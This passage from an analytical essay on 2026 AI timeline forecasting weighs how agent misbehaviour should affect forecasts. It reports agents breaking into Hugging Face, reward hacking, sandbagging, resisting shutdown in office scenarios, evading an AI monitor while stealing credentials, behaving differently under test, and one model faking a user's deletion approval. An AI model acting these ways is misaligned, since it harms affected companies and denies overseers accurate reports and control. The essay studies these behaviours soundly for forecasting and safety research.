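Cheating and sandbagging also suggest different motives. An agent that breaks rules to get a higher score has no obvious reason to underperform deliberately. The misbehaviour investigators found in July is therefore weak evidence against sandbagging by those agents, and inflated scores are, for now, a greater concern for forecasters than deflated ones. This could change if models began to care about how people would use the results. For example, a model that expected a high score to bring tighter restrictions would have a reason to do badly.

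Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. The model might try harder because it thinks it is being graded, or hide a skill that it thinks the test is meant to detect. It can also guess wrongly about how the test works, as the July agents did when they assumed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. An agent that withheld its flag for this reason would have been scored as failing the task even though it was helping to break into a real company.

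### Would a test have predicted it?

When the next incident happens, a forecaster can ask whether a capability evaluation would have predicted what the agent managed to do. Only results from before the incident should count, to avoid hindsight, and it helps to ask about each part of the incident separately. If an evaluation would have predicted it, the incident should change the estimate of when dangerous capabilities arrive very little, however alarming it is. The forecaster should instead consider what it shows about motives and safeguards.

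| Feat | What people knew beforehand | Effect on the capability date |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a simulated company | Models could write persuasive messages | None |
| Claude's break-ins using basic techniques | Models did well on much harder hacking tests | Almost none |
| Breaking into Hugging Face through unknown flaws | Models had found such flaws and taken over simulated networks | Small |
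| Hundreds of agents organising their own work for days | The benchmarks Epoch AI cited gave little indication of this | Possibly larger, if the forecast depends on cooperation |

If no test would have predicted a feat, forecasters need to find out why. The target may have been weaker than anyone thought, in which case the agent is no more capable than forecasters thought, but AI may need less capability to be dangerous. A large number of agents may have made a rare success likely, which evaluators could check by testing agents in groups. Or nobody may have tested for that skill, in which case forecasters have only learnt that AI can do one more thing.

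It would be more serious if an agent failed a good test of a skill and then used that skill in the real world. Suppose that in tests it could complete only hacking tasks that take an expert up to two hours, but it then completed one in the real world that would take an expert 16 hours, without help from other agents or an unusually weak target. That is three doublings, which would move the forecast date a year earlier at the current pace. If the agent had been holding back in the tests, its scores on other tests might also be too low, and the forecaster could no longer rely on them to set other dates.

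## Whether misbehaviour grows as models become more capable

Forecasters can use capability tests to estimate when a model will be able to cause a catastrophe. They also need to know how that model will behave, which nobody can test yet. The behaviour of 2026 agents is evidence about this only if later generations have similar tendencies.

The earlier forecaster who put q at 0.4 calculated a 24% risk in 2030, when the chance that the capability exists is 60%. But the forecaster had to estimate q from current models, and q describes the models that will exist when the capability arrives. If training halves q by then, the risk in 2030 is 12%, and it can never exceed 20%, even once the capability is certain to exist. If q rises to 0.6 as models improve, the risk reaches 24% about 16 months sooner.

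### Frequency, severity and detectability

Frequency is the share of runs in which a model misbehaves. Severity is how much harm the misbehaviour does, and detectability is the chance that someone notices it. A new model can be better than its predecessor on one of these and worse on another.

Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than its earlier models but, because it was more skilled, could do more harm when it did. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, quotes the company as calling it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the card, adds that more capable models choose methods that people find harder to follow, and that people have an incentive to supervise them less. Anthropic still judged the risk of significant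 harm to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Severity can also refer to motive. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places misbehaviour on a spectrum from ordinary errors, through harmful acts that serve an assigned goal, to a lasting objective incompatible with human control. It finds no study that has demonstrated such an objective in a deployed model. The break-ins of 2026 did more harm than the staged blackmail, but both belong in the middle of this spectrum.

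Anthropic found its real break-ins more serious than its earlier test results. This is only moderate evidence that severity is growing, because a model has less opportunity to do real damage in a test.

If misbehaviour becomes harder to detect, recorded incidents can fall while actual incidents rise. For example, a company's agents might cause 100 incidents in one year, of which staff notice 90%, and 200 the next year, of which staff notice only 40%. Recorded incidents would fall from 90 to 80 even though the true number had doubled.

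Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well a model can hide misbehaviour. The model had to do an ordinary task and a harmful one, such as stealing a login credential, on a Linux machine while an AI monitor read everything it wrote. Mythos 5.1 did the harmful task unnoticed in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning switched off, and in 13% with it on. Both rates were the highest of any model Anthropic had released. The researchers told the model to be stealthy and searched for the prompts that made it stealthiest, so the result measures its ability to hide misbehaviour rather than its tendency to do so. But if a later model did try to hide misbehaviour, this kind of monitoring would catch less of it.

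The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because the company overlooked its own break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

### Successive models on the same test

The best evidence about how often models misbehave comes from giving successive models the same test. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave ten models 35 simulated office jobs, five in each of seven industries. While reading emails and drafting documents, the model comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or cut its access to data, and an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deceiving its managers. The instructions don't mention either. Each model did every job 25 times, making 875 runs per model, and another AI model judged whether it had misbehaved.

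OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 12.5% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 4.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% and Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%, or about two runs. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than the full one, mini in 14.3% of runs and nano in 18.5%. An outside team wrote the scenarios, so the companies probably hadn't trained their models on this test.

Greater capability doesn't guarantee better behaviour, though. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs, compared with 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are different product tiers, so they don't show a trend between generations. But the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far larger than the change between any two successive models in the study, so a forecaster may learn more by asking which company will reach the dangerous capability first than from any average trend.

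Anthropic also sampled episodes throughout the training of each model since Claude Opus 4.6 and had a single AI judge look for cheating that had earned a reward. On a large group of coding tasks, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for the earlier models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had trained on, the share of episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

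The first of these improvements may be due more to the tasks than to the models. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent predecessors, the judge flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate but evidently still tried often, though most attempts earned nothing.

Old tasks can also miss new misbehaviour. Anthropic looked for models using or searching for credentials they shouldn't have. It flagged no episodes from Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of older tasks, but flagged 0.43% of episodes across the model's whole training mix, which included newer kinds of task. The 0.43% counts attempts that the model later abandoned. Researchers need a fixed test to compare generations of models, but such a test leaves out situations that only newer models encounter.

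Anthropic's broader audit shows uneven progress. It uses about 4,100 sessions per model, in which one AI model probes another in invented scenarios and a third scores the result. Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. It was also less honest than recent Claude models when it was under pressure from its instructions to assert something it believed to be false. In February, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 behaved about as well as Opus 4.5, though some kinds of misbehaviour had increased.

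OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misbehaved less than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more in METR's tests than any earlier model. The Next Web (2026) reports that Sol, without its safeguards, tried to exceed its authorised scope in 48% of OpenAI's tests, while OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, never did. These three comparisons use different tests, and a model could become less likely to sabotage its managers but more likely to cheat on hard programming tasks.

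| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench, OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 12.5% | GPT-5.5: 4.2% | Better |
| AM-Bench, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.2% | Better |
| Rewarded cheating in Anthropic's training | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12–0.44% | Mythos 5.1: 0.06% | Better |
| False final reports in Anthropic's training | Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% | Better |
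| Anthropic's broad audit | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse |
| METR's detected cheating | Earlier public models | GPT-5.6 Sol: highest rate | Worse |
| Exceeding authorised scope, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | Astra: 0% | Better |

Most of the measured rates fell, which is evidence that misbehaviour doesn't have to become more frequent as models become more capable. But the trend can reverse in a single generation, as it did with Sol.

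### How training can make a better model behave worse

Companies want agents that keep working when something goes wrong, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is useless for a task that takes days. The same persistence becomes a problem when no permitted method works, as it did with the research model behind most of the July attack.

Suppose 5% of training tasks are impossible to do as intended. An agent that admits this scores zero, and so does a weak agent that tries to cheat and fails. Once a model can cheat successfully one time in ten, cheating is the only behaviour that training rewards on those tasks, so it becomes more common. Faulty tasks that were harmless in training one generation of models can therefore teach the next generation to cheat.

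Something similar happened while Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1. Some tasks began at a login screen but didn't give the model a password. Training rewarded it for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on separate tasks with the same obstacle. Every production Claude model tried to guess the password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious hacks in about 20% of runs.

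The older models guessed passwords just as often, so this isn't evidence that guessing grows with capability. It is more worrying that the company missed the faulty tasks because it had checked new training tasks with older, less capable models, which couldn't find some of the hacks. When it checked again, it found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible.

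Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to misbehave. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in each hour, it has a 9.5% chance of misbehaving at least once in a 100-hour run. Even if training cuts the hourly chance tenfold, the 100-hour run still has a 1% chance, ten times the chance for a one-hour run before the training. The hourly chance may also rise during a run, as the July agents' chance of joining the message board did. Agents that communicate can also pick up each other's bad ideas.

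### How it can make a better model behave well

Developers can remove faulty tasks, stop rewarding cheating and train models directly on how to behave. After its audit, Anthropic removed the affected computer-use environments from future training runs until it could improve them, and added tasks that discourage hacking. It also found that weaker models could spot more of the possible hacks if given much more computing power, which helps it check tasks for a model more capable than any it already has.

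More capable models may misbehave less because they understand their situation better. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's reasoning recognised the threat, recognised the opportunity to misbehave, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and justified the model's choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all four in 99.8% of responses and almost never misbehaved. Gemini 3 Flash did all four in only 30% of responses but misbehaved in more than half, so some of its misbehaviour may reflect poor understanding, which should become less common as models improve. But an agent can understand that an action is wrong and still take it, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

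Persistence and the ability to run for longer are part of what makes an agent commercially valuable, whereas better alignment training takes deliberate work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. The measured rates of misbehaviour are compatible with this, because risk also depends on how severe the misbehaviour is and how widely people use the models.

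### Consistent aims or random mistakes

A model that fails in a different way each time is less likely to carry out a long plan against its developer than one that always pursues the same wrong aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure grows, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance is the part that changes. For example, if a model always picks the same wrong answer, its error is all bias. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Chinese Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question.

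The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

A model can become more incoherent, meaning that variance accounts for a larger share of its error, without misbehaving more. For example, its total error might fall from 0.40 to 0.10 while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%. Its random error would then fall from 0.20 to 0.08, and its consistent error from 0.20 to 0.02.

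This result is a reason for forecasters to give less weight to scenarios in which one agent holds to a hidden plan for months. It is less reassuring about reward hacking. The tasks in the study had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models had mostly been rewarded for the right things. Hägele and colleagues worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. The July attack fits that concern, since hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unwanted end. The models in the study are also much weaker than those agents.

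Working in groups could also make agents more consistent. When the researchers averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Agents that check each other's work might likewise make fewer random mistakes while keeping any bad goal they share.

### Fewer failures per run, more incidents

If use grows faster than the rate of misbehaviour falls, the number of incidents rises. Suppose a model misbehaves seriously in one run in 10,000, and people run it a million times a year. That produces 100 incidents a year. If its successor misbehaves seriously in only one run in 100,000, but people run it 100 million times a year, it produces 1,000.

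Rates measured in real use can sound negligible even when they amount to many incidents. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A company with ten million completions a day could have nearly a thousand workarounds daily without exceeding that rate.

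The calculation matters most for rare catastrophes. If one run in ten million leads to a catastrophe, a million runs carry a risk of about 10% that at least one will occur. If each run becomes ten times safer but the number of runs grows a hundredfold, the risk rises to about 63%. These figures assume that runs fail independently. Copies of one model share its faults, so many runs could fail together, or none could fail.

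More runs also give developers more chances to find and fix problems while the harm is small, which is a reason not to extrapolate incident counts many years ahead. But developers can only fix problems they notice, and fixes take time. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years.

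### What a model does when it recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour can fall even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises. The measured rate is then

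a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If its successor recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1%, an eightfold fall, even though the successor has the same tendencies.

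Nobody knows how much of the measured improvement comes from this. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, says that the model showed signs of recognising tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but attributes the increase more to how the model phrased refusals than to a change in its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 expressed about as much suspicion of being tested as earlier models did. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, mostly on an early version of Mythos 5.1. The tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to think it was being tested but didn't write so, which a count based only on what models write would miss.

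Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In some of Anthropic's cases, the early version seemed to think its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. A model may treat a suspected test as a game in which nothing matters, which would make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high. To correct that rate, researchers need to estimate how the model behaves both when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

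OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Even if the model never recognised that it was being tested, zero failures in 300 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. The Next Web notes that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Astra's improvement over Sol may well be real, but it deserves less weight than the same improvement in a model whose reasoning people could follow.

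Records of real work avoid part of this problem, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's internal monitoring suggests that Fable 5.1 works around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did. This supports the improvement the company measured in its audit, if the monitoring catches a similar share of each model's misbehaviour.

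## How forecasters revised their dates in 2026

Several forecasters published timelines before and after the attack on Hugging Face and explained what had changed their minds. If misbehaving agents were good evidence that dangerous AI will arrive sooner, forecasters should have moved their dates earlier after July and named the agents as a reason.

The AI Futures Project is the most useful case, because its forecasters publish dates every few months and explain how they calculate them. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In 2026 they moved the date earlier three times.

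### April: longer tasks and better coding agents

In April, three months before the attack, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists their reasons. METR had released a new version of its time horizons that showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had matched that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

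Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human three years. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower that to one year. On a simple exponential trend, cutting the required task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time. The faster trend presumably accounts for much of the remaining year or so of his revision.

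The forecasters gave some weight to the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue and to repeated predictions by company researchers that AI would soon automate AI research. None of their reasons concerned how agents behave when unmonitored.

Ryan Greenblatt also revised his dates because of what agents could do, although few people have described agents' misbehaviour in more detail than he has. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of a bit more than 2. His evidence was that models could now often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results were easy and cheap to check.

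### August: a forecast from coding uplift

The project's next forecast appeared on 16 August, less than four weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The forecasters wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much (they got slightly shorter)". Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Halstead, who was publishing a forecast with them for the first time, gave January 2029.

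They had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they added two other methods, and they preferred the one based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that engineers work no faster with AI than without it, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

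d × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with (uplift − 1) doubling every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff put average uplift at 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about two months. AI Futures Project lengthened that to 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

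| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Measuring today's uplift matters more than anything else in the calculation, because the first two alternatives both come from real measurements and give dates more than two and a half years apart.

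The other new method uses revenue. The forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed what revenue the company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. The method's weakness is that revenue can also rise because a company finds more customers for its existing models.

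Kokotajlo got similar dates from uplift, revenue and time horizons when he put them into the project's full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. He found this agreement somewhat encouraging. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

Kokotajlo also checked his date against the *AI 2027* scenario. Real events were still behind the scenario. At 75% of its pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% figure.

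Misbehaviour isn't an input to any of these calculations. It can affect the uplift method indirectly by making agents less useful, as in Halstead's possible alignment bottleneck, but that makes the date later. Kokotajlo had known for weeks that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company when he wrote that he was "not aware of any other arguments or considerations strong enough" to push him significantly away from the result.

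A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecast noticed that Kokotajlo had even lowered his estimate of the chance that an AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, from 25% to 23%. The change is too small to mean much, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack alarmed him into expecting such AI sooner.

The August forecast reflects only what the public knew by then, because the detailed accounts of the attack appeared ten days later.

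### Four reactions from one forecaster

Cotra helped write one of those accounts, and her forecasts cover the whole year. On 14 January, she predicted that the longest time horizon METR had measured by the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending METR's trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December, but her forecast was higher because progress might have sped up.

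By 5 March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5. That is about 1.3 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two months, though Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol makes Cotra's January forecast difficult to grade. METR's June estimate for the model is less than half of Cotra's median if cheating counts as failure, and more than eleven times that median if it counts as success.

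*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026) was about what agents would do with their abilities. Cotra already expected very fast progress by then.

On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) called a new METR report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and "much bigger" than the attack. The report gave evidence about AI capabilities and, on a naive reading, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Cotra's comparison is strong evidence about what moves forecasts, because few people outside OpenAI knew the attack better or had described it more dramatically.

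### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

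They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimated speed-up depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies gave 1.4 times. A milestone 24 months away at the old rate would be 12 months away at twice that rate, 17 months at 1.4 times, and 22 months at 1.1 times.

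The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. Progress may slow down if it came from a company buying more computers and the company stops buying them, but if AI is doing the research, each better model can help build the next one faster. METR's team guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

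Outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version.

### Why a doubling is more than it sounds

Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for the company's overall progress to double. Models improve because the company trains them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress from better methods must more than double. For example, if better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now arrive three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

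Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If only labour increases, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, so Cotra's range of two to three becomes four to nine.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and staff numbers are not growing fast enough to compensate. Allowing for that, Cotra guessed that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive. The guess is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff had informally put their own productivity gain at about twelve times.

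Under the August formula, a new estimate of present-day uplift can move the date a long way even if nothing else changes. With an uplift of 10 in place of Kokotajlo's 2, the Automated Coder is only about one doubling away, or five months. Cotra's figure covers all research labour, whereas Kokotajlo's covers coding, so neither of them made this forecast.

### November: the largest revision

Four days after Cotra's post, the AI Futures Project moved its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a milestone beyond the Automated Coder called the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would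 probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They wrote that many sources of evidence had influenced them, METR's report most of all. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August it had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

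Bayes' rule allows a large revision only after an unlikely observation, and the forecasters had recorded how unlikely this one was. Their August model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which favoured the fastest progress. Nobody at the project seems to have published a comparable probability for the July attack, so the same check isn't possible for it.

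Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028.
- Running the project's full model and keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

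The last method applies Bayes' rule by simulation. It would be more convincing if more of the simulations had matched. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, either the event was one of the model's rare cases or the model is wrong. The forecasters looked for reasons why theirs had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the forecast later.

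The forecasters wrote about misalignment as a reason to act. They argued that it was urgent to pause or slow down frontier development because companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Patel's revision is perhaps the clearest, because Patel's level of worry and predicted dates changed at different times and for different reasons. After interviewing Cotra about the attack, Patel was much more worried about misaligned AI but still expected superintelligence in perhaps five to ten years. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) moved the date to 2030 at the latest and thought it could come as early as 2027, citing AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research.

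Christiano's view also seems to have become more urgent. In September, he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year. In a November interview with Patel, he said AI was on course for very rapid progress and might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz's summary gives no new probability, so the two statements can't be compared directly.

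| Month | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Time horizons, better coding agents |
| April | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | The same |
| August | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Uplift, revenue, time horizons |
| August | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | The same |
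| November | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November | Patel | Superintelligence | Five to ten years away | By 2030 | Progress in checkable fields, faster AI research |

### Did they move too far?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it, then became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, which does not bear on the main disagreement. People with long timelines often accept that AI will become very good at AI research. They doubt that it will then quickly become good at everything else, because it will still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Nothing they have learnt since November should change that view.

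This objection is stronger against the forecast for all white-collar work than against the one for AI research. The kind of catastrophe a forecaster has in mind also matters, because a superhuman AI researcher inside a badly monitored company might be dangerous even if it were mediocre at legal work.

METR's team ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the main models as a cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli suggests that researchers may also have been given more computing power for experiments. If that explains much of the acceleration, the share due to AI is smaller than 80% and progress is less likely to keep accelerating. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

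Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many of the revisions were months overdue, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this acceleration themselves.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Many forecasters therefore had reason to shorten their timelines in 2026 even if no agent had ever misbehaved.

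### Telling the attack apart from the capability news

The attack and the acceleration happened at about the same time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI published its detailed account on 26 August and announced Astra's "Critical" hacking ability on 1 September. Anyone who shortened their timeline that summer could have been reacting to any of these developments.

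The smallest of Kokotajlo's three revisions came straight after the attack. Between December and April, with no comparable incident in the news, he moved his date by well over a year. Between April and August, when the attack was disclosed, he moved it by about seven months, and he could explain that change from his other inputs. In November he moved his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher by about a year or more.

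The reasons forecasters give for revising their dates aren't always the real ones. A forecaster who has just read about hundreds of agents breaking into a company may choose a slightly shorter doubling time without noticing why. Lifland and colleagues also say that evidence other than METR's report influenced them in November, and some of it may have come from the incidents. The incidents could also have legitimately affected capability forecasts, since they showed large groups of agents dividing up difficult work. So the published reasons show that these forecasters could justify their new dates without citing misbehaviour, but not that misbehaviour had no effect on the dates.

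Because the AI Futures Project's dates assume maximum technical speed, they also can't show whether misbehaviour makes timelines longer by provoking pauses and laws.

Crowd forecasts are also hard to use as a test, even though many people contribute to them and they change daily. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's August forecast, gave the median date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, as February 2033 on 4 September, nine days after the detailed accounts of the attack. A single reading can't show whether the median had moved. Even a sudden change on 21 July or 26 August would be hard to interpret if the question covered only capability, since some users might be reacting to the agents' hacking skill and others to their motives.

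Asking forecasters about an incident before it happens would be more informative. In 2025 METR ran a pilot study in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave forecasts conditional on hypothetical results. Researchers could do the same with hypothetical incidents, for example by asking for the median date of the Automated Coder if agents break into a bank using skills that tests had already revealed, and then if they use skills that no test had revealed. The difference between the two answers would show how much of a forecaster's revision comes from capability, without the influence of other news.
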